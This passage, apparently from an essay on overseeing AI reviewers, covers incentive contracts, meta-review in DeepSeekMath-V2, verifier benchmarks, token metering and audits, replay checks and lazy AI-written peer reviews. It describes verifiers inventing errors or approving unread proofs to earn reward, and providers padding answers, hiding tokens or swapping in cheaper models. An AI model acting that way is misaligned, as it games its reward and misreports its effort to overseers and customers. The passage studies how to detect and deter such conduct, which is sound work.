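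In the running example, one output in ten is flawed and investigating costs 1. Suppose the overseer pays *n* for a report of no flaw and a bounty *b* for a demonstrated flaw. A reviewer that doesn't investigate gets *n*, and one that does expects 0.9*n* + 0.1*b* − 1. Investigating is worthwhile only if *b* is at least *n* + 10, so paying for reports of no flaw just raises the bounty needed. With *n* = 0, this is the earlier bonus for pointing out the actual flaw, and the overseer pays 1 on average. With *n* = 2, the bounty must be 12 and the average payment rises to 3.

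A reviewer may also hold back part of what it found. In an example from Ben-Porath and colleagues, an employee demonstrates her ability by producing a result, but she can show her employer a worse one than she achieved. They prove that the employer can always ask for her best result, whatever either side's preferences. Under a general condition on the evidence, the principal can name the most useful item in advance, which removes two of the seven stages of a fully general procedure. Search costs don't change this finding. An overseer might likewise ask for the most severe flaw the reviewer can demonstrate.

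Evidence can also show which of two search methods the agent used, if the two methods can never produce the same evidence. A crash report does this for a flawed program. For a sound program, the nearest equivalent is a record of test results that nobody could produce without running the tests.

### Rewarding the analysis as well as the verdict

A computer cannot confirm a flaw in an ordinary written proof by running the proof, so somebody has to judge whether the flaw is real. A *meta-review* is a second check on whether the problems named in a review exist and support the review's verdict. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used meta-review to train a verifier, a model that checks proofs.

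They collected 17,503 competition problems that require proofs, had an earlier model write proofs, and had mathematicians grade a sample. A grade of 1 meant a complete proof, 0.5 a proof with minor errors, and 0 a proof with a fatal one. The verifier had to summarise any problems and then give a grade. If the expert's grade was *s* and the verifier's was *s*′, the reward for a correctly formatted report was

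1 − |*s*′ − *s*|.

This rewards the grade but ignores the problems the verifier cites to support it. A verifier could give a bad proof the right grade, invent an error to justify that grade, and receive the full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts score the verifier's analyses, trained a meta-verifier on those scores, and multiplied the original reward by the meta-verifier's score. The table shows the effect if the meta-verifier makes no mistakes.

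| Proof | Verifier's report | Reward for the grade alone | Reward with meta-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal gap | Finds the gap, grades 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fatal gap | Invents a different error, grades 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fatal gap | Reports no problems, grades 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete | Invents a minor error, grades 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Complete | Reads everything, reports no problems, grades 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Complete | Reads nothing, reports no problems, grades 1 | 1 | 1 |

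Meta-review also removes the reward for hedging. Under the original reward, a verifier that always gave 0.5 was guaranteed at least half the maximum reward. With meta-review, it has to name real minor errors.

The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs it had not trained on, while its grades stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier assigned these quality scores, so part of the rise may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier scores highly.

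As the last two rows of the table show, meta-review can't reveal whether a verifier who reports no problems read the proof. Such a report contains nothing to confirm, so it earns the same either way. In training, the experts' grades made careless approval risky, since approving a proof with a fatal gap earned nothing, but an overseer without such grades lacks that protection.

Shao and colleagues used the same idea to train a model to assess its own proofs honestly. When they asked the model to write a proof and check it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They then weighted the proof at 0.76 of the reward and the self-assessment at 0.24. A model with a fatally flawed proof receives 0.24 if it describes the flaw accurately and nothing if it claims the proof is correct. A model that writes a correct proof and recognises it as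 correct receives 1.

### Eight reviews of the same proof

*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons, using 888 model-written proofs in university-level mathematics that experts had annotated. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but it both rejected the proof and gave reasons that matched the experts' for only 55.1% of them. About a quarter of its correct rejections rested on wrong or incomplete reasons, and a reviewer paid by verdict would have received full payment for them.

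They also trained their own verifier, adding one change at a time. The table shows its results on 94 proofs kept out of training.

| Version | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Reward for the verdict | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Reward for the analysis as well | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| More expert-annotated difficult proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| More valid proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% |
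| Acceptance only if eight passes all accept | 79.4% | 85.0% |

Rewarding the analysis improved the verdicts by 4.8 points, but the test was so small that this gain amounts to only a few proofs. The choice of training examples mattered at least as much. Difficult proofs are mostly invalid, and training on more of them made the verifier too likely to reject proofs.

In the final version, the verifier checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if every pass does. Repeating the check is the usual substitute when a reviewer can't prove that it searched thoroughly. If each pass independently caught 60% of flaws, a flawed output would survive all eight less than once in a thousand times. But passes by the same model are far from independent. Given the single-pass figures, eight independent passes would reject almost every invalid proof and accept only 19% of valid ones. The actual passes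 accepted 15% of the invalid proofs and 79% of the valid ones, so the verifier mostly makes the same mistakes each time.

This limits what extra passes are worth. In the running example, one pass is worth about 4.35 and eight passes are worth 4.79 if we apply the earlier formula for the value of an imperfect review to Kong and colleagues' rates. The seven additional passes add 0.44 in total, so the overseer should buy them only if each costs less than about 0.06.

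### Who checks the meta-reviewer

Judging a review can be much easier than writing one. Kong and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b as their meta-verifier, and it agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time when it could compare against the experts' analysis. Working alone as a verifier, the same model rejected only 38.7% of invalid proofs. The difference shows how much the experts' analysis helped, and an overseer usually has no such analysis.

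The meta-verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2 does not have one. Shao and colleagues argue that its task is still easier than finding problems from scratch, and that models learn it from fewer examples. They eventually used it to help grade new proofs automatically. The verifier analyses each proof many times, and the meta-verifier repeatedly assesses every analysis that reports a problem. If majority votes confirm enough of the analyses that gave the lowest grade, the proof gets that grade. If no analysis finds a genuine problem, the proof gets a 1. The remaining proofs are sent to human experts or discarded. This procedure entirely replaced human grading in the last two rounds of training, and spot checks found that the grades agreed well with experts' judgements. However, a proof whose only flaw is one the verifier always misses will get a 1, and training on that grade teaches the next verifier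 to miss the flaw too.

Meta-review saves money only on reports that name a flaw. Suppose reviewing an output costs 1 and checking one claimed flaw costs 0.1. If one output in ten is flawed and the reviewer is honest, checking every claimed flaw costs 0.01 per output on average. Checking a report of "no flaws found" means repeating the review, which costs 1.

A paid meta-reviewer can also be lazy. If nearly all claimed flaws are real, a meta-reviewer that confirms every claim without reading it is nearly always right, so the overseer again cannot tell whether the work was done. Hiring someone to check the meta-reviewer creates the same problem with the new checker. The overseer could plant invented flaws among the claims to catch a meta-reviewer that confirms everything, or it could make the final check simple enough to do itself, such as running a program on one input.

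### Paying for a second inspection

When a reliable check is expensive, the overseer can save it for the cases where it matters most. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) models a customer who sees a free but rough sign of quality and can then pay for a better one. An earlier version, *Clause for Concern* (Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues), gives the example of AI-written code. Compiling it is an almost free test, and the customer can then decide whether to hire an expert to read it.

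The cost of inspection can use up the customer's entire gain. In one of Saig and colleagues' examples, the AI provider can do nothing at no cost, or spend 1 to produce something worth 2 to the customer. The customer can't tell which happened without an inspection that costs 1. To get the work done, the customer must pay 1 for the inspection and 1 to the provider, which leaves nothing. If inspection were free, the customer would keep 1.

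The customer can induce the highest effort at the lowest cost by inspecting after only one result of the free check and paying for only one result of the inspection. This holds when the results of the check and the inspection are independent at any given level of effort, and higher results of each become relatively more likely as effort rises. Finding the best contract is computationally intractable in general, but manageable when the provider has only a few options.

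It makes sense for the overseer to inspect when a reviewer claims a flaw. Suppose that confirming a claimed flaw costs the overseer 2 in the running example, so that inspecting every claim costs 0.2 per output. By the formula for the cheapest bonus, rarer checks need a larger bounty but not a larger average payment, so the overseer could inspect one claim in a hundred and spend 0.002 per output on inspection. Saig and colleagues prove that no best contract exists, because the customer can always save more by inspecting less often and promising a larger bounty.

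They consider this unrealistic and propose two limits, either of which ensures that a best contract exists. Under the first, the provider can't rely on a promised rate of inspection. Under the second, payment after an inspection can't exceed payment without one, which suits cases where inspection mostly uncovers faults. Reviewers also need some way to know that inspections take place, because an overseer that owes a bounty only for flaws it confirms saves money by not looking.

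### Paying for compute

If evidence is scarce, the overseer could pay for the work instead. The table shows what a reviewer keeps on average under three payment rules when it investigates at a cost of 1, spends 1 on useless text, does both, or does neither.

| Payment rule | Neither | Investigates | Pads only | Investigates and pads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.2 for each 1 spent on compute | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
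| 15 for each demonstrated flaw | 0 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

Under a flat fee, the reviewer gains most by doing nothing. Metering gives it a reason to use compute, but pays the same for an investigation as for an equal amount of padding, so the reviewer earns most by doing both. The bill proves how much compute the reviewer used, but not that it learned anything. In Nie and colleagues' experiment, described at the start, one method caught twice as many invalid proofs as another with the same number of tokens.

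Sellers have been moving towards metering. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar 3* reports that the coding assistant GitHub Copilot began switching to charges based on token use in June 2026, because a flat subscription had charged much the same for a short question as for an autonomous session lasting hours. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding agents' token use varies so much and is so hard to predict that charging by consumption will probably remain the most practical option for now.

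Padding can be very profitable. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, tested five ways a dishonest provider could lengthen a model's answers. Each one made the average answer more than ten times as long on all four models, while accuracy fell by an average of only 1.88 percentage points. The customer could see every token and the provider counted them correctly, so checking the bill would not have exposed the padding.

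Payment by results removes the reason to pad, but may also cut useful work. In *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had one model play an employee who supervises another model's work. They told some employees to keep the work going and others to get a correct result cheaply. On software repairs, the second group used 9,400 tokens per task, compared with 21,100 for the first, and succeeded almost as often (48.2% compared with 48.8%). On the hardest repairs, though, the second group succeeded only 25.0% of the time, compared with 39.8% for the first. Because the employees were following instructions, the experiment doesn't show how models or people would respond to payment.

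The stopping rule may explain part of the loss. Xu and colleagues recommend maximising verified results per dollar, which means continuing only while the next dollar yields more than the average dollar so far. Suppose a reviewer's first pass finds 60% of flaws and a second pass finds another 24%. In the running example these are worth 6 and 2.4, and each pass costs 1. The second pass is worth more than it costs, but the rule would skip it because it lowers the return per unit of cost from 6 to 4.2. An overseer should instead base pay on results minus costs.

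Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, analyse an agent that receives a share of the results and secretly chooses both a model and a number of tokens. A model's accuracy after *x* tokens is *M*(1 − *e*^(−*kx*)), where *M* is the highest accuracy it can reach and *k* is how quickly it gets there. If each token costs *c*, the agent spends nothing until its share exceeds

*τ* = *c*/(*Mk*),

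and the best share for the principal, if only one model is available, is the square root of *τ*. If the model must first use 1/*k* tokens before its accuracy starts to rise, as when a reviewer has to read a large program before testing it, the smallest share that gets any work done more than triples.

The choice of model is harder to influence. Suppose a cheap model can reach 60% accuracy with a *τ* of 0.01, and a better one can reach 90% with a *τ* of 0.09. The agent switches to the better model only if the agent's share exceeds about 73%. If perfect accuracy is worth 100, the principal keeps 48.6 by paying 10% and getting the cheap model, but 21.3 by paying 73% and getting the better one. The principal therefore settles for the cheap model, although the better one would produce more for the two of them together.

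Any such contract needs a measured result because, as Su notes, an agent paid for claiming success will always claim it. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) also acknowledges that treating AI agents as if they maximised money partly conflates them with the companies providing them.

### Auditing the meter

An overseer that pays by the token may not be able to see all the tokens it pays for. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) explains that providers often show only a summary of a model's reasoning but charge for all of it. In one example, the bill included 2,624 reasoning tokens that the customer never saw.

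*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) distinguishes between a provider that overstates its token count and one that generates useless tokens. An accurate meter rules out only the overstatement. The paper also argues that an audit should check whether the number of hidden tokens is reasonable for the question and whether they contributed to the answer. *CoIn* (2025) proposes a trusted third party that checks the reported count against records the provider can't later change and tests whether the reasoning is relevant to the answer.

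Statistical tests can expose false token counts. In *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025) designed an audit that caught misreporting after fewer than about 70 outputs, while keeping the chance of accusing an honest provider below 5%. However, *Token Inflation* (2026) concludes that greater transparency can't guarantee an accurate count as long as the provider controls the evidence.

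Chen and colleagues designed an audit for padding. The auditor sends each question twice, once as it is and once with a change that should make the answer longer. The change lengthens an honest service's answers much more than those of a service that already pads. In tests, the audit had an average detection rate of 85.1% and falsely flagged fewer than 2% of honest services. It flagged 7 of 15 commercial services for behaviour consistent with padding, which doesn't prove intent. A thorough reviewer might also look suspicious, because its reports are already long and may not grow much.

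### Replaying the work

A stricter check is to run the model again on the same input and compare the results. This would expose a provider that charged for an expensive model and used a cheap one. But the results rarely match exactly. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model, set to always choose its most likely next token, gave 80 different answers to the same question in 1,000 runs. Small rounding differences, which depend on the hardware and on what else the server is doing, can change a token and everything after it.

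Karvonen and colleagues avoid this problem by having the provider and the checker share the random seed that determines which token the model picks. The checker then runs the finished text through the model in a single pass and computes which token the model would have chosen at each position. More than 98% of the tokens match. With 300 tokens, the checker can tell almost perfectly whether the provider ran a compressed version of the model. A single pass takes less computer time than generating the text again because the computer can process all the tokens at once. An overseer can also check just a random sample of outputs.

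Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2025), in *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability*, replay only short pieces of an output. Writing a 792-token answer took 32.13 seconds and checking its last 50 tokens took 2.59. If *f* of an answer's *k* segments are false and each of *q* checkers replays *r* random segments, the chance of detection is

1 − [C(*k* − *f*, *r*) / C(*k*, *r*)]^*q*,

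where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. When a provider has replaced the whole answer, one segment is enough. When 2 of 20 segments are false, five checkers replaying five segments each have a 95% chance of noticing. But they replay 25 segments between them, so a single checker could replay all 20 and be certain for less.

Chong and colleagues' method requires identical hardware and software. Karvonen and colleagues' method tolerates some differences but needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) notes that users can't turn off random sampling in some leading models. Cryptographic proofs could convince an outsider without revealing the weights, but at the speeds Karvonen and colleagues cite, preparing one for a 2,000-token answer would take about six weeks.

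A replay shows that a certain model produced certain text from a certain input, but not that the model looked in the right places. This is the more basic limit for an overseer, because a report produced with little effort still replays perfectly.

### Reports that imitate effort

Overseers had more reason to treat a long, specific report as a sign of hard work when writing one required reading the material. Hakobyan (2026), in *Buying the Right to Monitor*, models what happens to academic peer review when AI lets reviewers produce plausible reports with almost no effort.

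In the model, people differ in how costly they find careful reviewing, and each can decline an invitation, accept and do the work, or accept and submit an AI-written report. Accepting costs 0.08 in time and trouble. A report that looks careful earns the reviewer 0.25 in reputation. An AI-written one earns a fraction *γ* of that, where *γ* measures how convincing the AI is. A lazy reviewer therefore gets

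0.25*γ* − 0.08,

which is positive once *γ* exceeds 0.32. Below that level, only conscientious people accept, and all of them do the work. Above it, everybody accepts, and the share who do the work drops at once from 100% to 12.5%. The journal receives more offers to review and learns less from the reports.

If *γ* is read as the chance that a lazy report passes for a careful one, then just below the threshold every convincing report comes from someone who did the work, while just above it only about 31% do. The numbers are illustrative, and the model assumes that AI-written reports contain no information, which is too pessimistic for a capable AI reviewer. But such a reviewer can always write a fluent report without investigating, so its *γ* is above the threshold from the start.

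Detection helps only partly. In Hakobyan's main analysis, reviewers don't anticipate it, so it can only remove bad reports after they are written. Just above the threshold, a journal that catches half of the lazy reports discards 44% of all reports, and the share of careful ones among the rest rises to 22%. The journal's best response is to combine detection with accepting more papers, which compensates authors for the extra polishing they do when reviewers read carefully. No combination of these measures fully restores the quality of selection.

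If reviewers did expect detection, and lost another 0.05 when caught, the same payoffs imply that a detection rate above 57% would make lazy reports unprofitable even if they looked perfect. To detect such reports, the journal would need a sign of laziness other than how the report reads. According to the LessWrong post *AI's latest casualty*, the machine-learning conference ICML hid a marker in the papers, visible to models but not to people, and caught 506 reviewers who had used AI against the rules. Of these, 51 had done so in more than half of their reviews.

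An overseer of AI reviewers can't identify careless reports by their AI authorship, because AI writes the careful ones too, but it can ask for details that only the work could produce. Suppose a reviewer must list the results of 20 tests that anyone can repeat, and the overseer repeats two at random. If the reviewer made up half of the results, and the invented ones are wrong, the overseer has a 76% chance of finding at least one. A report that finds no problems can then include some evidence that the reviewer did the work, though the reviewer could still have chosen 20 tests that the program was sure to pass.
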